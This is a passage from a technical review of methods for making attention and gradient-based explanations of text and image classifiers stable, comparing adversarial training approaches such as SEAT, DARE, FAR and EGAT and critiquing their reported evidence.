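The idea responds to *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in simple recurrent classifiers often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores. Kitada's *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) describes a second finding, that small changes to the attention could change the prediction. But Jain and Wallace are better known for the reverse result, that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. Training against attention noise may reduce the sensitivity that Kitada describes, but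 it does not stop different weights from giving the same prediction and could make that problem worse.

### Noise on the scores

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, used a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. The model gives each word a score $\tilde a_t$, and softmax turns the scores into weights $a_t$ that sum to 1. The prediction depends on the weighted average $h_a = \sum_t a_t h_t$. The noise is a single step of length $\varepsilon$ on the scores, and training minimises the clean loss plus the noisy loss:

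$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\quad g = \nabla_{\tilde a} L(\tilde a), \qquad \min_\theta\; L(\tilde a) + \lambda L(\tilde a + r),$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The chain rule shows which words the noise affects:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde a_t} = a_t\,(h_t - h_a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_a}.$$

The noise lowers a word's score if its vector supports the correct label more strongly than the average does, and raises it if the support is weaker. Scores change most for words that already have a lot of attention.

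In an invented example, the word "dull" carries evidence of 4 for the label "negative" and "plot" carries 0. Their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.97. Adding noise of length 1 to the attention scores shifts the weights to 0.64 and 0.36, and the probability falls to 0.93. The model can counter the noise by widening the gap between the two scores, which makes the attention sharper. It can also copy the evidence into the vector for "plot", since a recurrent network passes information between neighbouring words. The prediction would then no longer depend on the attention weights, so they would not explain it.

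Kitada and Iyatomi also propose a variant that builds the noise for each word from the differences between its score and the others:

$$r_t = \alpha_t\cdot\frac{d_t}{\lVert d_t\rVert_2}, \qquad d_t = (\tilde a_t-\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_t-\tilde a_T), \qquad \lVert\alpha\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

They argue that dividing by the length of $d_t$ amplifies small differences in attention. But each attention score is a single number, so $r_t$ can only raise or lower it, by at most the length of $\alpha_t$. If the search for $\alpha$ starts at zero, the single gradient step gives exactly the same noise as the simpler method. Any difference in results must then come from the implementation, the choice of $\varepsilon$ or chance.

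### Accuracy and agreement with gradients

Kitada and Iyatomi tested both methods on ten datasets: four for classification, four for question answering and two for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives results for one dataset of each kind. "Agreement" is the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and gradient-based scores. The performance measure is F1 for SST, accuracy for bAbI task 2 (a set of short reasoning puzzles) and micro-F1 for SNLI.

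| Training | SST | Agreement | bAbI 2 | Agreement | SNLI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 0.65 | 45.1 | 0.46 | 78.6 | 0.76 |
| Embedding noise | 79.6 | 0.65 | 79.5 | 0.66 | 79.0 | 0.81 |
| Random attention noise | 81.9 | 0.53 | 80.6 | 0.58 | 79.2 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial attention noise | 81.7 | 0.85 | 82.3 | 0.63 | 79.2 | 0.79 |
| Difference-based variant | 82.2 | 0.88 | 85.4 | 0.71 | 79.3 | 0.82 |

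The difference-based variant had the highest agreement on all ten datasets and the best or tied-best performance on nine. Random noise alone produced most of the improvement in performance, including 2.6 of the 2.9 points on SST, but it lowered agreement on eight datasets. The adversarial direction therefore mattered more for agreement than for performance.

Higher agreement between attention and gradient scores is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem, because the gradient scores depend on the attention weights. The model takes a weighted average of the word vectors, so the gradient for each vector is multiplied by that word's attention weight. If training concentrates the attention on a few words, as it did in the published heat maps, the gradient tends to concentrate there too. This tends to raise the Pearson correlation, which depends most on the largest scores.

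Attention noise was also easier to tune. Performance stayed almost constant for $\varepsilon$ up to 30, while large embedding noise reduced it. This makes sense because even extreme noise on the attention scores leaves the model with a weighted average of the same vectors.

Kitada and Iyatomi did not test BERT or measure whether attention stays the same when the text changes. Kitada reports that a later version, based on virtual adversarial training, can also learn from unlabelled text. On six datasets, the later version's attention agreed better with evidence marked by people, which is a gain in plausibility.

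### SEAT

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, replace the attention weights $w$ of a trained model with new weights $\tilde w$. Let $y(x, w)$ be the prediction for text $x$ with attention $w$. The new weights count as "stable and explainable attention" if they meet three conditions for every text:

- **Similar predictions:** $D_1\big(y(x,\tilde w),\,y(x,w)\big)\le\gamma$.
- **Similar top words:** $V_k(\tilde w, w)\ge\beta$, where $V_k$ is the top-k overlap.
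- **Resistance to noise:** $D_2\big(y(x,\tilde w),\,y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\big)\le\alpha$ for all $\lVert\delta\rVert\le R$.

$D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the difference between two predictions. Training turns the conditions into one objective:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_1\big(y(x,\tilde w),y(x,w)\big)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w)+\lambda_1\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R}D_2\big(y(x,\tilde w),y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

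Projected gradient descent finds the noise $\delta$. Top-k overlap has no useful gradient, so $L_{\text{top-}k}$ instead sums the differences between the old and new weights over the top $k$ words under each set of weights, then divides by $2k$. Hu and colleagues set $k = 7$, about a third of the words in a typical sentence from three of their four datasets.

The noise condition limits how much the prediction changes when the attention changes. Hu and colleagues argue that new random seeds and altered inputs disturb the attention, so a model that is robust to disturbed attention will also be robust to them. This argument supports stable predictions but not stable explanations, because an explanation is stable only if the attention itself changes little when the text does.

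Changes in attention were measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69 (with natural logarithms). One test added random noise to the embedding of a single token, and another replaced a randomly chosen word with its closest synonym. Neither test searched for the change that would alter attention the most. The results below are for BERT on two sets of film reviews.

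| Training | SST: embedding noise | SST: synonym | Rotten Tomatoes: embedding noise | Rotten Tomatoes: synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.005 | 0.315 | 0.010 | 0.585 |
| Adversarial embedding noise | 0.267 | 0.175 | 0.510 | 0.473 |
| Adversarial attention noise | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| SEAT | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

SEAT's F1 score was within half a point of ordinary attention's on both datasets (90.7 against 91.2 on SST). Hu and colleagues tested the effect of random seeds only on a recurrent network and published plots rather than averages. SEAT's attention varied less between training runs on three of the four datasets.

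Nearly flat attention could produce SEAT's very small divergences even if the ranking of words is unstable. If the weights in a 20-word sentence are all close to 0.05, and two words with weights of 0.0501 and 0.0499 swap places, the ranking changes but the divergence is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The tests did not compare the rankings before and after perturbation. It would also help to replace a word that should matter, such as "dull" with "gripping". If the attention hardly changes, it is probably not responding to the words at all.

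Hu and colleagues' ablation strengthens this concern. For BERT on SST with stronger embedding noise, the divergence was 0.140 for ordinary attention, 0.114 with only the noise term, 0.006 with only the top-k term and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with both. The top-k term pulls the new weights towards the ordinary ones, but the embedding noise changed the ordinary weights considerably. If the new weights hardly changed, they cannot have stayed close to the ordinary weights on both the original and the altered text.

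### Stability from a larger learning rate

Adversarial training takes extra computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues showed in May 2026 that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can make gradient-based attributions more stable if its learning rate (step size) is large enough.

In a model with a single weight $\theta$ and loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. Training therefore converges only if the curvature $h$ is below $2/\eta$, which is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a rate of 0.5. This is curvature with respect to the model's weights, whereas stable attributions need low curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights.

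The theorem compares SGD solutions $\Theta_1^*$ and $\Theta_2^*$ for constant learning rates $\eta_1 < \eta_2$. It states that, on average and approximately,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(H_x(\Theta_2^*))\big]\lesssim\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(H_x(\Theta_1^*))\big],$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(H_x)$ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. It makes three assumptions:

- Training is close to convergence and stable.
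- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in the weights and the input.
- A quantity $c(x)$, which compares the size of each layer's activations with their sensitivity to the input, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The proof combines two known bounds into an upper limit of $2/(\eta c)$ on input curvature. The actual curvature is this limit minus some slack, and the next step is to argue that the slack shrinks as the learning rate rises, but for a given limit, less slack means more curvature. With $c=1$, if the limit falls from 2 to 1 and the slack from 1.5 to 0.2, the curvature rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The theorem therefore also requires the slack to shrink by less than the limit does, which makes the experiments important.

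Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for small image changes that turned the attribution as far as possible from its original direction. Their sensitivity score runs from 0 to about 2. On the Imagenette photographs, raising the learning rate of a ResNet50 from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the sensitivity of the simple gradient from 0.61 to 0.10, while accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Adversarial training reached 0.21, and a gradient penalty reached 0.11 but took about four times as long. Both used the smaller learning rate, so the comparison does not show how they would perform with the larger one.

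The gain did not extend to every case. For a smaller network on CIFAR10, the sensitivity of the simple gradient fell from 0.35 to 0.24, but the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.11 to 0.14. The attack also did little to preserve predictions, since changing the log-probabilities by 10 lowered its score by only 0.001. The theorem does not cover optimisers that adapt their step sizes, such as Adam, a common choice for fine-tuning BERT.

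### Why softmax attention often misses out

For attention weights, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a different result, about entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the weight. Let $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ be the lowest entropy an attention layer can reach. The largest possible change in its weights,

$$\max_{A'}\lVert A'-A\rVert_2 \quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{Ent}(A')>\mathrm{Ent}_{\min},$$

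shrinks as $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ rises, because fewer sets of weights remain possible. The result assumes that the weights sum to 1 and the number of tokens is fixed.

With two tokens, the maximum entropy of the attention weights is 0.69. If the minimum is also 0.69, the weights must stay at (0.5, 0.5). A minimum of 0.5 allows a change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), a distance of 0.85. If the minimum is 0, the weights can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that the minimum falls exponentially as the attention layer's weight matrices grow, and they found that these matrices grow with the learning rate. A larger learning rate therefore allows larger changes in the attention weights. The theorem does not show that a small change to the input can cause changes that large.

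They replaced softmax with kernel-based attention to test whether normalisation was the obstacle. Kernel-based attention applies a fixed function to the vectors it compares and multiplies the results, without making the weights sum to 1. The table gives the sensitivity of five attention-based explanations on Imagenette for vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers like BERT's. Rollout and flow trace attention through several layers.

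| Explanation | Softmax: small rate | Softmax: large rate | Kernel: small rate | Kernel: large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the larger learning rate made four of the five explanations less stable, while with kernel-based attention it made three more stable and one less stable. Kernel-based attention thus restored some of the benefit of the larger rate, but four of the five explanations were still less stable than with softmax and the small rate. Of the functions tested, only GELU produced this benefit. On CIFAR10, the larger rate made three of the five explanations more stable even with softmax.

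The entropy result may also explain a side effect of adversarial attention noise. Training with this noise tends to sharpen attention, and sharper attention can change more. In Hu and colleagues' recurrent network, attention trained this way changed more under embedding noise than ordinary attention did on all four datasets (0.047 against 0.019 on SST). But the synonym test on BERT showed the opposite, so sharper attention does not always change more.

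### If attention is not what the model used

In a reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. The weights show how much each vector contributes to the average, but not which words the information in that vector came from.

SEAT's comprehensiveness results suggest that this is a serious problem. Some of the published scores exceed 1, the largest possible drop in probability, so they are presumably percentages. If so, removing the words SEAT ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence on SST by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.003 for ordinary attention. In Chen and Ji's word-mask experiments, deleting the five words LIME scored highest lowered an ordinary BERT's confidence by 35.9 points. The tests were not identical, but the gap suggests that neither kind of attention identified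 the words BERT relied on.

SEAT's noise condition can favor a model whose predictions don't depend on its attention weights. Ideally, according to Hu and colleagues, noise of any size would leave the prediction unchanged. Any attention weights would then give the same prediction, and Jain and Wallace used that result to argue that attention is not an explanation.

Stable attention can still help someone who uses it only to find a relevant passage. A medical coder benefits if the highlight falls on the right diagnosis and stays there when a doctor rewords the record or the hospital retrains the model. Retraining is a real concern because attention-based explanations of clinical text varied widely between training runs. This use requires plausibility and stability, but not faithfulness. For someone checking why the model chose a code, stable but unfaithful attention can be worse than unstable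 attention. The model might start relying on a drug name instead of the diagnosis while the highlight stayed on the diagnosis, and the user would see no sign of the change.

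## Training on the attributions themselves in DARE and EGAT

Noise on embeddings or attention trains a model to keep its prediction, so any gain in the stability of its explanations is a side effect. The direct alternative is to put the change in the attribution into the loss. If $A$ is the attribution, $d$ measures the difference between two attributions and $x'$ is an altered version of the input $x$, the objective becomes

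$$\min_\theta\Big[L(x)+\lambda\max_{x'} d\big(A(x'),A(x)\big)\Big].$$

For the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$, moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) leaves the output at 1.00, so ordinary adversarial training has nothing to correct. The new attribution term penalises this move heavily because the attribution switches from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

### Gradients of gradients

Many attributions contain the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Training the model to make that gradient steadier requires differentiating it again, this time with respect to the model's weights. For $f(x)=wx^2$, the input gradient is $2wx$. The training step uses its derivative with respect to $w$, which is $2x$, while an attacker who wants to change the gradient uses its derivative with respect to $x$, which is $2w$.

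Computing these second derivatives takes a lot of memory, because the software must store the backward pass that produced the attribution to differentiate through it. Integrated Gradients repeats that pass at every point on its path. With 20 points and two versions of a text, one training example can require storing 40 passes.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, avoid second derivatives by training on predictions only. They shift each input at right angles to its explanation and train a new model to keep its output unchanged. For example, the gradient of the max function at (1.00, 0.99) points along the first input, so raising the second input to 1.01 should leave the output at 1.00. The output instead rises to 1.01, an error that ordinary training can correct. A model that responds to only one direction near an input has the same gradient direction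 throughout that neighbourhood. They tested the method only on small images of clothes and digits.

### How DARE attacks medical text

In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) adapted the earlier word-substitution attacks to medical text and then trained classifiers to resist them. They measure fragility as the change in the attribution divided by the change in the text. This ratio, $r$, corresponds to the $k$ used with TransformerExplanationAttack. If a text has several labels, they sum the attributions for all the labels, and the attack must leave every predicted label unchanged. They measure the change in the text with a model trained to score the similarity of clinical sentences, since a general model might miss medical differences.

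In one patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft, the attack changed "much better or happier" to "much better or anything". The probability of the predicted rating stayed at 1.0, but the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the attack was −0.32, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The two texts had a similarity of 0.99. Most of the published results fit a ratio $r$ of attribution change, (1 − cosine)/2, to text change, 1 − similarity, which here gives 0.66/0.01 = 66. If the similarity model had given 0.98, $r$ would have been 33, so $r$ is very sensitive to small errors in text similarity when two texts are nearly identical.

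DARE also takes its substitutes from a masked language model. To choose a model for each dataset, Ivankay and colleagues hid the words one at a time and counted how often the original was among a model's top five predictions. On abstracts about cancer, the rate was 91% for PubMedBERT, which was trained on medical papers, and 73% for the general-purpose DistilBERT.

The attack first ranks the words by the gradient of the attribution change. That gradient is zero at the original text, where nothing has changed yet, so DARE adds a little noise before computing it. The attack then goes down the ranking, skipping common function words. For each word, it tries five substitutes and keeps the one that changes the attribution most without changing the labels. It stops once it has replaced 5% of the words. For long hospital records, the limits are three substitutes per word and 0.5% of the words.

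Some of these substitutes still change the medical meaning. When DARE attacked a more robust model on the Zoloft review, it turned "sexual dysfunction" into "nerve dysfunction", a different side effect, yet the original and altered texts had a similarity of 0.93.

### Two defences on three datasets

Ivankay and colleagues fine-tuned a different model of roughly BERT's size on each dataset.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Model | Maximum tokens |
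|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Reviews | 215,063 patient reviews, five rating levels | RoBERTa | 128 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer | 1,852 abstracts, ten possible labels | BioLinkBERT | 256 |
| MIMIC-III | 59,647 discharge summaries, 50 diagnosis and procedure codes | Clinical-Longformer | 4,096 |

The first defence is ordinary adversarial training, with word substitutions that raise the classification loss. The second adapts FAR, a framework for training stable attributions that Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, had developed for images. The image version follows gradients from one pixel value to the next, but the points between two word embeddings correspond to no text. The text version therefore uses DARE's substitutions to find an altered version $s_{\text{adv}}$ of a text $s$, then minimises

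$$(1-\delta)\,L(s_{\text{adv}})+\delta\, d\big(A(s_{\text{adv}}),A(s)\big).$$

The attribution $A$ is always Integrated Gradients during training. The weight $\delta$ is 0.85 for the cancer abstracts and 0.7 for the drug reviews, so the attribution term has most of the weight in the loss.

The table gives the average cosine similarity under attack, with $r$ in brackets. A better defence has a higher cosine and a lower $r$.

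| Dataset and attribution | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: Integrated Gradients | 0.06 (2.2) | 0.46 (1.3) | 0.65 (0.8) |
| Cancer: DeepLift | −0.09 (2.6) | 0.09 (2.2) | 0.24 (1.6) |
| Cancer: simple gradient | 0.67 (0.76) | 0.81 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.35) |
| Cancer: attention | 0.66 (0.77) | 0.74 (0.59) | 0.86 (0.30) |
| Drugs: Integrated Gradients | 0.48 (3.3) | 0.49 (2.8) | 0.86 (0.8) |
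| Drugs: DeepLift | 0.25 (4.1) | 0.36 (3.7) | 0.77 (1.2) |
| Drugs: simple gradient | 0.89 (0.69) | 0.91 (0.45) | 0.93 (0.35) |
| Drugs: attention | 0.72 (2.1) | 0.78 (1.1) | 0.86 (0.73) |

FAR lowered $r$ by 38% to 76%, while adversarial training lowered it by 10% to 48% on the same two datasets. Attention weights are never negative, so even two unrelated sets of weights have a positive cosine. The high cosines for attention therefore do not mean that it was the most stable method to begin with.

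Some of the gains from adversarial training came from changes in text similarity. On MIMIC-III, $r$ for Integrated Gradients fell from 2.8 to 2.5 because the altered texts were less similar to the originals (0.80 instead of 0.82). The explanations were no steadier, and their cosine stayed at 0.0. The drop from 3.3 to 2.8 on drug reviews has largely the same cause.

The comparison also favours FAR because it trained on substitutions from DARE, the attack used in the test, while adversarial training used a different attack. FAR also altered 60% of the texts in each batch, compared with only 30% for adversarial training. A fairer test would use an attack that neither defence used in training. Even then, failing to find a damaging edit would not prove that none exists, and Ivankay and colleagues warn that DARE guarantees no minimum level of robustness.

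More stable attributions came with worse classification on the cancer abstracts. F1 on unaltered texts fell from 0.82 with ordinary training to 0.78 with adversarial training and 0.73 with FAR. Accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 with FAR, but accuracy can look high when most of the possible labels don't apply to a given text. With FAR, precision dropped from 0.78 to 0.62 while recall stayed at about 0.90, so the model assigned more wrong labels. Since the attribution adds up the scores for all predicted labels, the extra labels might have made it steadier by averaging out changes. On drug reviews, both defences raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92. On MIMIC-III, adversarial training lowered F1 from 0.64 to 0.60.

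MIMIC-III has no FAR result, probably because training would have needed too much memory. Even on four data-centre GPUs, FAR's batches held only four cancer abstracts or eight drug reviews, compared with 32 and 64 for adversarial training. A discharge summary can be 16 times as long as the longest abstract input. Stable explanations might matter most for hospital records, which are also the hardest texts to train on in this way.

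Ivankay and colleagues did not test whether the steadier attributions were faithful. A model could also lower the attribution term by giving nearly the same explanation for every text.

### Stable attributions on the wrong evidence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, object to training for stability alone because a stable attribution can still highlight a spurious feature. Suppose all the negative reviews in a training set come from a website that ends each review with the word "verdict". The word is spurious because it goes along with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a review negative. A classifier could still rely on it, and its attribution could highlight "verdict" however an attacker rewrote the rest of the review.

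The highlight on "verdict" would still be faithful and useful to anyone checking the model. The problem is the model's choice of evidence, which training for stability does not improve.

Ordinary adversarial training can even make that choice worse. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use a linear model to explain why. Suppose a relevant feature and a spurious one always have the same value. The model can give the relevant feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 0.5. Noise of length $\varepsilon$ shifts the first model's output by at most $\varepsilon$ and the second's by at most $0.71\varepsilon$, because the attacker has to divide the noise between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the spurious feature. If the attacker may change every feature by $\varepsilon$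 at once, this advantage disappears unless the spurious feature has a larger scale.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. Their experiments did not test whether training on attributions has the same effect.

### What EGAT adds to the loss

EGAT (explanation-guided adversarial training) tries to control both the stability of the attribution and where it points. Its loss is

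$$L = L_{\text{cls}}+0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{guide}}+L_{\text{reg}}.$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss. The adversarial term compares an image $x$ with an altered version $x'$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)+0.2\,\lVert A(x)-A(x')\rVert_2.$$

EGAT penalises changes in attribution only on inputs $x'$ found by projected gradient descent to raise the classification loss, not on inputs found to change the attribution as much as possible. It computes the attribution with Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their gradients to produce a coarse heat map.

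$L_{\text{guide}}$ pulls the heat map towards a guide map that is supposed to mark the relevant region. Earlier methods took such maps from human annotations. Chen and colleagues instead use a greyscale copy of the image, arguing that its contrast picks out object boundaries. But brightness is a poor measure of relevance. In a greyscale photograph of a black dog on snow, the snow has high values and the dog has low ones, so the loss encourages attention to the background.

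$L_{\text{reg}}$ blends two images of the same class and trains the model to predict the correct label and produce a matching blend of their heat maps. It also rewards heat maps with small total scores, which conflicts with the guidance term when the image is bright.

### What the theory covers

The main theoretical argument concerns two images with the same object but different backgrounds. If $\Delta$ is the change in the background and $\nabla_b f$ the gradient with respect to the background, then

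$$\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le\lVert\nabla_b f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast the explanation can change. The result assumes that object and background are separate parts of the input and that the label depends only on the object.

The formula supports the objection that stability alone is not enough. A model with a constant background gradient of 0.5 has a perfectly stable explanation, so $\kappa=0$, but a background change of length 1 could still move its output by 0.5. EGAT must therefore also reduce the background gradient. Chen and colleagues argue that it does, but they do not prove it. A greyscale guide cannot ensure this reduction, because it does not separate the object from the background. The proof also treats the explanation as the input gradient, whereas the main experiments use Grad-CAM.

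A second theorem bounds EGAT's error on new images under attack. Its proof requires the classification error to change gradually with the input, but that error is either 0 or 1 and jumps at the decision boundary.

### Accuracy under attack and in new settings

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on VLCS, which combines about 25,000 images from four sources, and Terra Incognita, which has about 11,000 wildlife photographs from four camera locations. They attacked the predictions with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

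The reported 37% gain in robust accuracy matches the percentage-point difference on VLCS, where EGAT averaged 62.8% and the best alternatives averaged 25.9%. EGAT's clean accuracy was similar to that of the other methods.

The comparison did not include a model trained only with projected gradient descent, so it does not show what the attribution terms add. The ablation suggests that the guidance adds little robustness. Without $L_{\text{guide}}$, average robust accuracy across all eight sources and locations was 58.1%, slightly above the full method's 56.5%. The guidance also did not consistently improve the explanations, since it raised comprehensiveness in four of the eight cases and improved sufficiency in only two.

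For the out-of-distribution tests, Chen and colleagues trained on one VLCS source and tested on another, in all twelve combinations. EGAT's accuracy averaged 65.9%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training and 63.6% for a gradient penalty. EGAT ranked in the top three of six methods in every combination, with an average rank of 2.17. SGDrop, which hides the most salient features during training, had the next-best average rank, 2.83.

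The ranking may be partly due to a copying error. For SGDrop and another method, DRE, three pairs of sources have identical accuracies in both directions, to two decimal places, which is very unlikely to be chance. For example, SGDrop scored 40.85% both when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09 and when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101. EGAT scored 74.20% in the second case.

Replacing the greyscale guide with human-made ones raised the accuracy of the model trained on Caltech101 from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. This supports the idea of guiding attributions, but human-made guides require the annotation work that the greyscale maps were meant to avoid.

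Chen and colleagues also report that EGAT takes only 16% longer per epoch. The comparison is probably not with ordinary training, since Mehrpanah and colleagues count an extra forward and backward pass even for one-step adversarial training, and a ten-step attack would add about ten. But the Grad-CAM terms can take little computation. In ResNet-50, only an average and one linear layer separate the last convolutional layer from the class scores, so the gradients of those scores at that layer are fixed weights. Keeping such a heat map stable therefore mostly means keeping the features stable, which gives little direct control over the pixel gradients that other attribution methods use.

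### Attribution methods outside the training loss

FAR trained only on Integrated Gradients, but the simple gradient, DeepLift and attention also became steadier. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a possible reason for the simple gradient's improvement. In a one-layer model, the size of the weights and the curvature of the output function limit how much both the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients can change, so training that reduces either quantity can make both steadier. The improvement in attention is more surprising, because Mehrpanah and colleagues found that gains for gradients often did not carry over to attention in image classifiers.

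To show that the result holds more widely, Ivankay and colleagues would need to attack explanations from LIME, SHAP or word deletion. These methods compare outputs on texts with missing words, and FAR's loss places no constraint on such texts. The tests should include an attack not used in training, and random substitutions as a control. Training on a different attribution, such as DeepLift, would show whether the benefit depends on Integrated Gradients.

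EGAT has much less evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a newer version of Grad-CAM, but they trained a separate model with each and measured its accuracy. This shows that the training works with several attribution methods, but not that one model's explanations are stable under all of them. Their only evidence on stability is heat maps for three images, before and after attacks on the prediction.

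The missing experiment would attack the Integrated Gradients of a model trained with Grad-CAM, while holding the prediction fixed, and test whether they change less than in a model with only standard adversarial training. The claim about spurious features needs a separate test, such as replacing the background behind an object and checking whether the prediction stays the same and an attribution method not used in training still highlights the object.

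## Ordinary and explanation-aware adversarial training compared under attack

In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) trained the same classifier with and without an attribution term in the loss, then attacked both versions to test whether stable explanations need that term. Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, protected them better than most methods designed for the purpose. But the evidence comes from one small network (ResNet20), one set of 32 × 32 colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and one attribution method (GradCAM).

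GradCAM, which EGAT also uses, takes its heat map from the last convolutional layer. In ResNet20, this layer has 64 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid of activations. For class $c$, the heat map is

$$h_c = \mathrm{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_k a_k\Big),$$

where $a_k$ is the grid for channel $k$ and $w_k$ is the average gradient of the class's output with respect to that grid. If the output for "ship" rises with a channel that responds to hulls, the cells containing a hull get high scores. The map uses the same late features from which the network computes its prediction.

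### What an attacker might want

Hahnemann and colleagues sort attacks by what they do to the prediction and the explanation, following Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a 2024 survey.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | change | ignore |
| Explanation-only | ignore | change |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | change |
| Explanation-preserving | change | preserve |
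| Dual | change | change |

TextFooler is a prediction-only attack, while TextExplanationFooler is prediction-preserving. An explanation-preserving attack could deceive an analyst who treats odd highlights as a sign of tampering. The sender of a phishing email might prefer a dual attack, which would change the label to "legitimate" and move the highlights to harmless words.

An attack on the explanation can be untargeted, making the heat map as different from the original as possible, or targeted at a particular map. The main target in the Karlsruhe experiments was a square. For an altered image $\tilde x$ and target map $r$, the targeted attacks minimise

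$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma\, d\big(h(\tilde x), r\big),$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference and $L_{\text{pred}}$ rewards keeping or changing the label, depending on the goal. Projected gradient descent searches for the best alteration, and no colour value may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range.

A weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. In a test of dual attacks, the label changed quickly, but the heat map took at least 200 steps to settle, so Hahnemann and colleagues used 500 steps. They also had to change the dual attack's prediction loss. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit, so an attack that maximised it kept making the wrong prediction more confident at the expense of changing the explanation. This attack produced the square for only 22.6% of images on undefended models. Targeting the most probable wrong label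 raised this to 99.3%.

### The losses with and without explanations

PGD-AT is the standard form of adversarial training. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the altered image, $\mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde x), y)$. TRADES trains on the clean image and penalises any difference between the clean and altered predictions:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big).$$

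If a two-class model gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of 0.9 before an attack and 0.6 after it, the PGD-AT loss is 0.51. With $\lambda=1$, the TRADES loss is 0.11 for the clean image plus 0.23 for the change in the model's probabilities. MART penalizes such changes more when the model gives the correct label a lower probability.

The explanation-aware versions add differences between heat maps. Let $h'$ be the heat map from the model before adversarial training and $h$ the one from the model in training. X-PGD-AT adds

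$$\lambda_e\, d\big(h(\tilde x),h'(x)\big),$$

and X-TRADES adds

$$\lambda_1\, d\big(h(x),h'(x)\big)+\lambda_2\, d\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big).$$

X-MART extends MART in a similar way. Hahnemann and colleagues also adapted the loss from *Robust Attribution Regularization* (RAR) to GradCAM. The result is the PGD-AT loss plus $\lambda_e\, d(h(x),h(\tilde x))$. They describe X-PGD-AT as equivalent to FAR, but the text version of FAR is closer to RAR because it compares two explanations from the same model.

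The comparison includes two defences that do not train on worst-case changes. ATEX, from *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, shifts inputs at right angles to their explanations. CRC keeps explanations similar under random changes.

### Fooling rates and their price

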